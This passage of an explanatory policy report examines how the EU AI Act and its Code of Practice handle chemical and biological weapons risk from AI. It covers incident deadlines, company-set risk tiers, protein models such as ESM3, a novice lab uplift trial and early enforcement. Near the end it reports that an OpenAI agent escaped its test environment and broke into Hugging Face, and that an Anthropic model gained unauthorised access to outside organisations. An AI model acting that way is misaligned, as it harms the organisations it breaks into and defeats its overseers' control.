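| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | An intruder copies Heron's weights |
| Death | 10 days | A laboratory worker dies after following Heron's bad advice |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | The worker survives with serious injuries |

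The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, even indirectly. If Tarnholm learns on 3 March that Heron's advice contributed to an accident that badly injured a laboratory worker, its report is due by 18 March. If the worker dies on 9 March, the ten-day limit applies. On a literal reading, that limit also starts on 3 March, so the deadline moves forward to 13 March.

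Tarnholm must report the incident even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that Heron caused the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Tarnholm can leave the root cause analysis, including what the user asked and which safeguards failed, for these later reports.

These deadlines suit a theft or a laboratory accident better than a deliberate epidemic. Investigators might need months to find out who caused an outbreak and whether that person had used a chatbot. Tarnholm could meet its ten-day deadline and still report long after the first deaths. Monitoring Heron's users is therefore more likely than incident reporting to give early warning of a biological attack.

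If the police arrest a Heron user before an attack, nobody has suffered harm and none of the four deadlines applies. The Code calls this a near miss. Tarnholm may have to reassess its framework and update the Model Report, but it has no separate duty to report the near miss within days. Microsoft had asked the chairs to drop reports on near misses, and the final text comes close to that.

### What the company decides for itself

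The chapter sets no numerical limit for acceptable CBRN risk, such as a number of deaths at a given probability or a test score that should stop a release. It also does not require any particular biological test. Tarnholm chose the uplift study, the stand-in tasks and the 30-point boundary.

Suppose a competitor, also invented, runs the same study but starts its tier 3 at 50 points. If a model produced a gain of 40 points, Tarnholm would limit it to vetted users, while the competitor would make it available to everyone, with filters. Both companies could comply with the Code if they justified their tiers well enough.

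There is a reasonable case for this freedom. Regulators have no record of AI-assisted attacks to calculate a limit from, and a compulsory test would quickly become outdated. Developers could train their models to do well on it, and once most models got nearly every question right, it would no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The term "state of the art" avoids tying the Code to one test, because the glossary defines it as going beyond the best practice that providers accept. When one company develops a better biological test, the standard for the others can rise without an amendment to the Code.

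The chapter, under which a company sets its own risk limit and has to defend it to a regulator, was also an improvement on what companies were doing in 2025. CSET cited assessments which found that almost no companies had defined acceptable risk thresholds, and that fewer than half of the reviewed firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism.

Companies can still adjust their tolerance before a release after fixing their tiers in advance, because Measure 1.3 allows them to update their frameworks, provided they record what changed and why. Tarnholm could move its boundary from 30 points to 40 after seeing a disappointing result, although having to explain the change to the AI Office would make this awkward. CSET's further argument that fixing the tiers prevents such adjustments therefore overstates the protection.

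Experience has strengthened the case against this flexibility. In October 2026, researchers at GovAI and other specialists examined the rules in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (Sudarshan, Kara, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that companies have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the AI Office cannot easily compare companies' results. If Tarnholm reports a 12-point gain over a search engine and a competitor reports that its model beat 60% of virologists on a written test, nobody can tell from those figures which model is more dangerous.

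They also find that companies have mostly tested the version they offer to the general public, and paid less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, in which vetted users such as medical researchers may get a model with fewer restrictions. The Code's wording covers these versions, since its glossary counts those with limited or no safeguards as part of the model, but it gives no specific instructions for assessing them.

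Safeguards are just as hard to compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. Tarnholm's fall from 12 points to 3 depends on how skilled its coached volunteers were, and a more experienced group might have got more out of the model.

Martino Lena (2026) makes a broader objection in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. She argues that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions it has little power over, and that companies don't have to identify decisions such as when to stop testing as choices they made. The second point goes too far for signatories, who must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, and keep track of their key decisions so that they can show them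 to the AI Office on request (Measure 10.1). Her first point is harder to answer, because the office can challenge Tarnholm's reasons for choosing 30 points but has no number of its own to compare with that figure.

The arguments for flexibility are stronger for tests than for limits. New tests keep appearing, and a company with a better one should be free to use it. Setting a limit means deciding how much risk the public should bear, which is only partly a technical question, and a company that profits from a release is poorly placed to answer it alone. Companies can also choose their own tests and still report the results in a standard way, so several proposals since 2025 have sought common formats.

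### The chairs' call for updates

In a statement published with the Code in July 2025 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*), the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world but did not present it as finished. They said that it had required difficult trade-offs and that they had faced "challenging legal constraints".

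They asked the Commission to set up regular reviews and updates, "such as every 2 years", with input from independent experts. These reviews could be less thorough than the original nine months of drafting. In very rare cases, the Commission should also be able to make emergency updates that take effect immediately. Between reviews, the AI Office should give continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes.

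They also wanted the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the UK's AI Security Institute for recruiting leading specialists through higher pay, faster hiring and direct approaches to candidates. They proposed a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. They also proposed a separate unit to follow frontier AI developments, because the existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines.

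Staffing matters more under this Code than it would under a rule with fixed limits. An official needs little training to check whether a score exceeds a legal maximum. But the AI Office needs people who understand both AI models and biology to judge whether Tarnholm chose the right stand-in tasks, tested Heron hard enough and set a defensible boundary. In their statement, the chairs ask for "world-leading technical talent" but do not mention specialists in chemical or biological risk.

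## Specialised biological models and the limits of the rules

The Code's CBRN entry covers AI that could increase the harm done as well as AI that lowers the barriers to causing it, but many of the biological models that raise concern about greater harm may fall outside the rules. On 18 July 2025, eight days after publishing the Code, the Commission issued guidelines on which models count as general-purpose, and a model trained on protein or DNA sequences can easily fail their main test. If a model isn't general-purpose, its developer has no duty under Articles 53 and 55 to look for CBRN risk, however capable the model is.

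### The test in the July 2025 guidelines

The Act's definition depends on "significant generality", which a developer cannot easily measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test in paragraph 17. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

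The compute figure is a proxy for model size. Recital 98 of the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as general if they learned from a large amount of data, and training such a model typically takes 10^23 operations. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison, shows that the consultation draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after dropping several example models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research.

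The test includes language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The European Commission believes that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities".

Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations passes the main test, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it shows significant generality and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines give several examples of the first exception and none of the second. They don't mention protein or DNA models.

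The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so they matter a good deal to a company working out whether it has any duties under the Act.

### ESM3 under each test

ESM3 is a family of models from EvolutionaryScale that work with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest, so a researcher can describe a protein that doesn't exist and get a sequence for it. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and anyone can download it for research. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's online service, which has safety filters.

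Accounts of ESM3's training compute conflict. Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, gives about 10^24 operations for the largest version. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, give 1.07 × 10^24 for the smallest. That is almost certainly a mix-up. The guidelines estimate the compute of many language models as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small units of data on which a model trains. ESM3 has a similar design, and Qureshi and colleagues report 771 billion tokens for the small version:

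6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 operations

This is about a fifteenth of the threshold. To reach 10^24, EvolutionaryScale would have had to run the small model through all that data more than 150 times.

| Test | Largest ESM3 | Downloadable ESM3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 operations (paragraph 17) | Yes, about 10^24 | Probably not |
| Generates language, or images or video from text (paragraph 17) | Only if protein sequences count as language | Same |
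| Significant generality despite failing the main test (paragraph 20) | Disputed | Disputed |
| More than 10^25 operations, so presumed to be in the upper tier | No, about a tenth of that | No |
| Designation under Annex XIII | Possible only if the model is general-purpose | Same |

The version that outsiders can copy and run without EvolutionaryScale's filters is therefore the furthest from being covered by the rules. Even if protein sequences were confirmed to be a language, the rules would not cover this version, because it would still be below the compute threshold.

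### Protein sequences as language

In November 2025 Hopkins proposed two ways to bring such models under the rules without changing the Act. Her first is to read "language" in paragraph 17 broadly. ESM3 reads and writes strings of amino acids whose order carries meaning, much as word order does in a sentence. The guidelines mention "natural language" in an example but do not limit the term to human language. On this reading the largest ESM3 already meets the criterion, and the AI Office would only need to confirm it.

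Scientists do describe DNA and protein sequences as language. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, lists models that take in these sequences under "language". But the report was classifying data, not interpreting the guidelines, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

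Qureshi and colleagues think the guidelines mean human language, and the wording mostly supports them. The Commission chose language because models can communicate and reason with it. It named speech as a form of audio and said in a footnote that "text" includes computer code. It had evidently considered what else might count, but it did not include biological sequences. The guidelines also use a chess program as an example of a model that may generate no text, even though chess moves, like biological sequences, can be written as a string of symbols.

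Users can prompt ESM3 with keywords for a protein's function, but paragraph 17 is about what a model generates, and ESM3 mainly generates proteins. Hopkins's first reading is strained, although the Commission could still adopt it because the guidelines are its own.

### Generality within one science

Hopkins's second route is the exception in paragraph 20. She argues that ESM3 does in biology what the Commission says language models do in general, because it communicates in protein sequences, stores knowledge, and reasons across sequence, structure and function. It can design new proteins, predict their shapes, work back from a shape to a sequence, and label what a protein does.

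Those tasks are distinct but all concern proteins, and the Act doesn't say whether generality within one field makes a model general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues found support for both readings in the recitals. Even the smallest ESM3 model has more than the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98, but recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as the typical example.

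They also argue that ESM3 "plainly cannot" qualify under the guidelines, because even a model that writes song lyrics doesn't qualify if its tasks are narrow. This goes too far. The lyrics model fails because it can do only one kind of task, and paragraph 20 is meant for models that fail the main test but can do many kinds.

Hopkins also argues, less convincingly, that narrow biological tools should count as general if their outputs combine well, as when one model designs a viral genome and another predicts how dangerous the virus would be. The combination could be more dangerous than either tool alone, but the Act classifies models one at a time, and almost any program's output can be used as input to another.

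The second route is still the better of the two even without the point about combinations, but it works case by case. Hopkins wants the AI Office to publish criteria for biological generality, because developers who judge for themselves may reasonably conclude that the Act does not cover them, and the office might never examine their models.

### Designation and the proposed changes

If the Commission accepted that ESM3 is general-purpose, its developer would at first have only the lower-tier duties. The developer would have to assess CBRN risk only if the Commission then designated the model as equivalent to the most advanced ones. Annex XIII refers to biological sequences, which gives the Commission a reason to consider designating ESM3, and the Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2025.

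A designation would still need evidence. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and untested, and that their seven-step model combines obstacles such as getting materials and avoiding detection into a single step. A designation based on this alone would be easy to challenge. The Commission would also have to decide what "equivalent" means for a model that can design a protein but cannot hold a conversation.

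Hopkins and Qureshi and colleagues largely agree on the practical result. Hopkins says the guidance excludes these models "on its face" but thinks a clarification would fix it. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 "does not appear to be meaningfully regulated", and blame both the Act's vague definition and the guidelines' narrow reading of it. They propose four remedies, which could be combined:

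- The Commission reads "generality" more broadly and designates ESM3 under the existing law.
- It revises the guidelines, by dropping the language requirement, adding an exemption from it, or recognising generality within a specialised field.
- Lawmakers amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a model that meets the Annex XIII criteria even if it isn't general-purpose.
- The EU uses other laws, such as export controls or biotechnology legislation.

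They consider designation the easiest short-term step and would like revised guidelines alongside it. Amending the Act would take much longer, but it is the only change to the AI Act on their list that would clearly cover a model that does one dangerous thing very well. The others still require that a model be found to be general, which has little to do with how much harm a biological model can cause.

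Even a quick decision might not bind EvolutionaryScale immediately, because providers of models already on the EU market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### The case for leaving specialised models out

The simplest objection to covering protein models is that lawmakers chose to regulate general-purpose models, and protein models aren't general-purpose. Ruiz Serra and colleagues describe biological tasks as typically "narrow and domain-specific". If skill at several tasks within one science were enough to make a model general-purpose, weather models might be covered too.

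The duties also fit biological models poorly. The requirement to have a copyright policy, for example, does nothing for biosecurity. The upper-tier duties are more relevant, but Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that EU law presupposes methods for evaluating biological models that nobody has developed. It is therefore unclear how a company told to test ESM3 by the state of the art could comply.

Another worry is the burden on research, since academic institutions helped develop 85% of the models whose developers Ruiz Serra and colleagues analysed. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that the Act exempts research. The compute figures support her first point. Of 150 biological models with known training compute, at least three-quarters used less than 10^22 operations, so the existing threshold would spare most laboratories.

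Hopkins reads the research exemption as covering only models developed solely for scientific research, which would leave commercial products such as the largest ESM3 model subject to the Act. Ruiz Serra and colleagues think the exemption puts models used for scientific research and development largely beyond the Act's practical reach. If they are right, revising the language test would change less than supporters of the change hope, because most of these models are for research.

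The evidence of danger is also disputed. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) doubt that current biological tools add much to real-world risk, and want better threat models and experiments before governments rely on risk assessments. But they would focus on specialised biological tools rather than on all general-purpose models. The EU's rules do nearly the opposite, so this scepticism is a poor defence of the rules' current scope.

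Voluntary precautions don't fill the gap. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found documented safeguards for 95% of the frontier large language models in its database but only 1.4% of the other biological models. Many of those other models are probably too limited to need safeguards. But Ruiz Serra and colleagues cite work in which researchers got Evo 2, a large DNA model that anyone can download, to produce sequences closely resembling those of dangerous human pathogens. These computer-generated sequences are still some way from a working virus.

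The Code covers part of the danger indirectly. Signatories must test a language model with the tools it is likely to be used with, which could include a protein model. This testing helps when a chatbot operates the biological tool, but not when a trained scientist uses the tool directly.

### The Biotech Act and export controls

A biotechnology law might suit the problem better because it could regulate models based on what they can do to a pathogen instead of how general they are. The Commission proposed a European Biotech Act in 2025. According to Ruiz Serra and colleagues, the proposal treats biosecurity as central to EU life sciences policy and covers accidental release and dual-use research as well as deliberate misuse. But the AI provisions they describe mostly concern medicines. They include supervised environments for testing new biotechnology and a larger role for the European Medicines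 Agency in evaluating AI. Neither would require the developer of a protein model to check it for weapons risk before release.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could add such a requirement while the proposal is still under negotiation. They also point to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which cover some biotechnology but don't list biological models or their software. Adding them could restrict transfers out of the EU but wouldn't address misuse within it.

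### No revision by December 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had not published revised guidelines or announced a decision on whether ESM3 or a similar model is covered. In spring 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 text. A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but these appear to be mistakes, as it describes the same threshold of 10^23.

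The Joint Research Centre came closest to an answer with a report by Ruiz Serra and colleagues, which it announced on 24 August 2026 in *Biological AI models*. Ruiz Serra and colleagues write that the AI Act "does not fully capture" the specific risks of biological applications outside its scope. They recommend an independent scientific group to advise on biosecurity risks and on how to assess biological models, but do not propose new wording for the guidelines.

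Growth in training compute won't by itself bring specialised biological models under the rules. Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that training compute for the largest biological models had been growing about ninefold a year. Evo 2 used the most in their data, at 2.25 × 10^24 operations. A successor on that trend would pass 10^25 within a year. But the presumption at 10^25 applies only to general-purpose models, so a DNA model could pass that threshold and still be outside the rules.

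The threshold may also rise. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it, with tens of models expected to pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to a change. If it raised the threshold, fewer language models would automatically face the upper-tier duties, and biological models would be further from reaching it.

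## August 2025 to December 2026: the rules in use

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It used part of the year in between to hire outside specialists in CBRN risk to help judge whether companies' tests and safeguards are good enough. None of the enforcement steps reported by 6 December 2026 concerned chemical or biological weapons. The first cases arose from AI agents that broke into other organisations' computer systems.

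### The contract for CBRN work

The AI Office began seeking technical support for assessing systemic risks before the chairs had finished the Code. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) describes a €9 million tender for this work, open by 2 May 2025. According to the tender notice, five of the six lots each covered one kind of risk: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks. The Commission budgeted about €1.8 million for the CBRN lot, a fifth of the total.

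A consortium led by FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, won that lot. Its other members are SaferAI, GovAI, the American biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and two firms, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI promises the AI Office threat models (step-by-step accounts of how an attack might unfold), benchmarks for the scenarios in them, and assessments of the most advanced AI models. Siméon Campos of SaferAI had complained that companies almost never publish threat models for biology, and his organisation must now help supply them to the AI Office.

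SecureBio (2026), which announced its role on 3 February, will work on the contract for three years. It will:

- adapt existing tests for the Commission, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions about virology;
- write new tests for biological threats that the existing ones miss;
- check the quality of tests and compare models' scores with those of human experts;
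- build the software for running the tests consistently on each new model.

SecureBio's announcement gives no price. If the price was close to the budget, the six organisations share about €600,000 a year. That could pay for question sets and some expert time, but not for many large experiments with human volunteers.

The contract matters more because the AI Office is small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office had 140 staff before enforcement began, 40 of them working on AI safety. In July 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. The office has more support for cybersecurity than for CBRN risk, where it depends heavily on a contract that will expire. The Commission department that houses the office has a cybersecurity unit and also gets help from ENISA,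 the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### Biosecurity on the Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its 60 members advise on how to classify and evaluate models and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks from technology, as chair and Nicolas Moës of The Future Society as vice-chair.

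At least two of the panel's 60 members specialise in biosecurity. Cassidy Nelson signed the 2025 letter on a CBRN action plan on behalf of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Jassi Pannu is a physician who has worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Others may know the subject from testing models, but the panel has much more expertise in machine learning than in pathogens or chemical agents. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists eight areas of expertise. Two are about cybersecurity and none is specifically about chemistry or biology, although "misuse/deployment risks" could include both.

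The selection rules made it harder to assemble a large group of specialists, because the Commission took no more than three nationals of any country and weighed gender balance as well as expertise. Two people may be enough to spot a badly designed biology test if the office asks them in time, but they would struggle to review every leading company's biological evaluations alongside their own jobs.

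The AI Office also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, to support its testing of models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes his field as the safety, verification and control of AI systems. He is also on the panel's list of members.

### From drafting the rules to applying them

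Several of the people and organisations that now help to enforce the rules had earlier drafted them or campaigned over their content.

| Person or organisation | Earlier role | Role since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald | Chaired two of the working groups on systemic risk | Members of the panel |
| Markus Anderljung, of GovAI | Vice-chair of the group on risk management inside companies | Member of the panel; GovAI is in the CBRN consortium |
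| SaferAI | Sent comments to the chairs | Member of the CBRN consortium |
| The Future Society | Argued for tiered duties; one of its staff co-wrote the case for compulsory outside evaluation | Nicolas Moës is vice-chair of the panel |
| Cassidy Nelson | Co-signed a request for mandatory outside assessment of CBRN capabilities | Member of the panel |

Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, is a member of the panel, which advises the AI Office on evaluation methods. FAR.AI's consortium is paid to supply such methods.

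This is a reasonable concern. An organisation that has argued for years that AI could help someone make a weapon may find it hard to report that a model adds little danger. It also has a financial interest, because the AI Office is more likely to renew the contract if the office takes the risk seriously. SecureBio will help fit its own test into the Commission's methods, though others might prefer a different test. People who have worked together for years may also share blind spots. If they all picture the attacker as a novice with a chatbot, the office may hear little about state programmes or laboratory accidents.

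The case for using these groups is that very few people can do the work, so a regulator that excluded everyone with a record of opinions on AI and biosecurity would have almost nobody left. A tester needs to understand both how to get the most out of a language model and which laboratory steps are difficult, and many of the other people who understand both work for the companies being examined. Microsoft had warned in 2025 that few outside experts could assess these risks. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

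The overlap is less troubling than leaving the judgement to a company that is waiting to launch its model, since none of these groups profits from the sale. The closest conflict is a panel member advising on his own organisation's tests, and the usual remedy is for him to stay out of that discussion. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least see when a member should stay out.

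### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether a chatbot helps beginners with biology came out in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. Most earlier public studies had only asked people to plan experiments or look things up.

The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with almost no experience of the techniques involved. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions.

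For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, so they had to work out the method and pick the right supplies from a list that also contained useless ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

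The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would be a reduction, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less weight than the main result.

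The participants with models did get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily spot these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Over the weeks, participants who used the models became less convinced that the models were useful, while those without them became more convinced.

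These results support the critics who doubted in 2024 and 2025 that language models were adding much to biological risk. However, Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish, and far fewer did. With so few finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry one continuous project from start to finish, as an attacker would. The trial tested only novices, so it does not measure whether a model helps a trained scientist make something more dangerous, which the Code's CBRN entry also covers. The models date from mid-2025 and are several generations old. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

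The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Its members would welcome a finding of little uplift. However, the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the funders had no authority over the design.

The most useful finding for the AI Office is the gap between written tests and laboratory work. Models had already outscored experts on benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, yet made little measurable difference to whether novices could complete the work. The office's contractor is about to build that test into its assessments. A high score is a poor measure of what a novice can accomplish with a model's help, though it may still be a good warning that the model could help experts, who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer.

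The trial also shows that a model's risk tier can depend on which measure a company picks. Tarnholm, the invented company in the previous examples, placed a model in a higher tier if it raised novices' success by at least 10 percentage points. The models in this trial would have been in the lowest tier under the main result, a difference of minus 1.4 points, but one tier higher under the cell-growing result, a difference of 13.5 points. A company could defend either measure, and the Code does not settle which one to use.

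Trials like this are expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 hours in total. At an assumed €20 an hour, their pay alone would come to about €450,000, three-quarters of what the CBRN consortium would have for a year on the Commission's budget. The office will probably have to rely on companies for such trials and use its contractors to check them.

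### What companies report about their models

Some companies had publicly assessed their models' biological risk before the Act's duties applied. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. In July OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

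Both companies decided under uncertainty, and the trial does not prove either of them wrong. A developer that waits for a statistically significant result from a laboratory trial with novices might wait through several model releases.

Since then, companies have sent their reports under the Code to the AI Office, and the public sees a summary at most. Many developers also publish "system cards", their own accounts of how they tested a model, but these need not contain the same evidence as the Model Reports. An outsider who reads that a new model stayed below a company's biological threshold therefore cannot check whether the company told the AI Office the same thing, or how it justified the threshold.

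### GovAI's recommendations of October 2026

The AI Office sees more than the public but still has trouble comparing what it gets. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper by specialists in AI safety, governance and biosecurity dated 19 October 2026, identifies three problems: a lack of comparable results, uneven attention to trusted-access programmes, and the office's limited view of how companies watch for biological risks, pass warnings up to senior staff and act on them before and after release.

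Tarnholm's model Heron raised novices' success by 12 points without filters and by 3 points with them. Suppose Tarnholm gives 500 vaccine researchers trusted access to a version without the filters. If it relied on a report on the public version, it would justify the release with the 3-point figure, which is wrong for those 500 accounts. The 12-point figure would not be right either, because it came from novices, and a virologist might get much more out of the model. Tarnholm would have to test the unfiltered version with people like its real users and consider what happens if someone steals one of their passwords.

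The specialists made nine recommendations and prioritised five. They write that some depend on new guidance from the AI Office or on a revised Code. The last column below is an inference from the Code's wording, not the specialists' own classification.

| Priority | What the Code already has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the risks of trusted access | Counts versions with few safeguards as part of the model | Guidance on how to test them |
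| Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk | Monitoring after release, and deadlines for reporting serious harm | A revised Code, if companies are to report near misses quickly |
| Report how well safeguards work against biological misuse | Tests of safeguards, and a comparison of risk with and without them | Guidance on shared tests |
| Link each capability threshold to a named response | A framework that explains which safeguards will follow as capabilities grow | Probably nothing, if companies apply it strictly |
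| Report uplift in a standard format | Results in the Model Report, in whatever form the company chooses | Guidance for a recommended format; a revised Code for a compulsory one |

Much of this could therefore start without reopening the Code. The Code sets no short deadline for reporting near misses, which is the largest gap that guidance cannot fill.

GovAI's June 2026 report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, gives more detail on what a common format could contain. Sudarshan and Righetti want companies to use shared benchmarks and to report separate results for each category of biological risk, how easily people can get around the safeguards, and how often the safeguards block harmless questions. The last figure matters because a filter that refuses everything about viruses would do well on a test of dangerous questions alone but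 would be useless to a hospital. They also want a separate judgement for each way a company offers a model, and stronger safeguards as uplift grows within a tier, not only when it crosses into the next.

A common format has the same weakness as a compulsory test, because companies could train a filter on questions like those in the benchmark and leave it weak elsewhere. The Code lets companies use other tests as well, which would limit this problem. GovAI has an interest here because it belongs to the consortium that supplies the AI Office with benchmarks, but common reporting would be just as useful if someone else designed it.

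The AI Office already chairs a Signatory Taskforce, in which companies that signed the Code discuss how to apply it. They could agree there on a shared format for reporting uplift long before the Code is revised. The drawback is that the companies with the most to gain from an easy format would be the ones discussing it, and biosecurity specialists would depend on the AI Office to include them. The drafting raised a similar problem, because providers had their own workshops with the chairs.

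### Enforcement since August 2026

When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it listed CBRN incidents first among its examples of large-scale harm, before loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This could matter for CBRN risk because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company weakened a biology test or ignored its result.

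The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55, and these may have touched on CBRN risk. Nemko Digital's public account, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), describes the subjects more broadly as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

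The requests that drew the most attention followed two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that had opposed much of the Code's risk list. In separate tests, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on the Euronews report, the companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient.

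In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen said that the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. All three affect CBRN risk, though none is specific to weapons. Monitoring, for example, may reveal a user who keeps asking about a nerve agent. If the office sets standards on these points in a cyber case, it could later apply them to a biological one.

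In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel had held a special meeting on loss of control and related subjects on 9 October, so both the panel and the Commission were focusing on agents that autumn.

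That choice is easy to defend, because the break-ins had happened and nobody has publicly identified a comparable chemical or biological attack carried out with a model's help. But incidents are a poor guide to priorities when the first clear case could be a disaster. Without an incident, the AI Office would have to examine CBRN assessments on its own initiative, and with 40 people on safety, this would take time from its work on agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) records domestic criticism in early October of the pace and resources of enforcement.

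### The November letter and the checking of claims

In November 2026, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, published an open letter to the leaders of the member states. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted the Commission to follow up its requests for information by using its full range of powers as needed, from evaluating a model itself to fining the provider or removing the model from the market.

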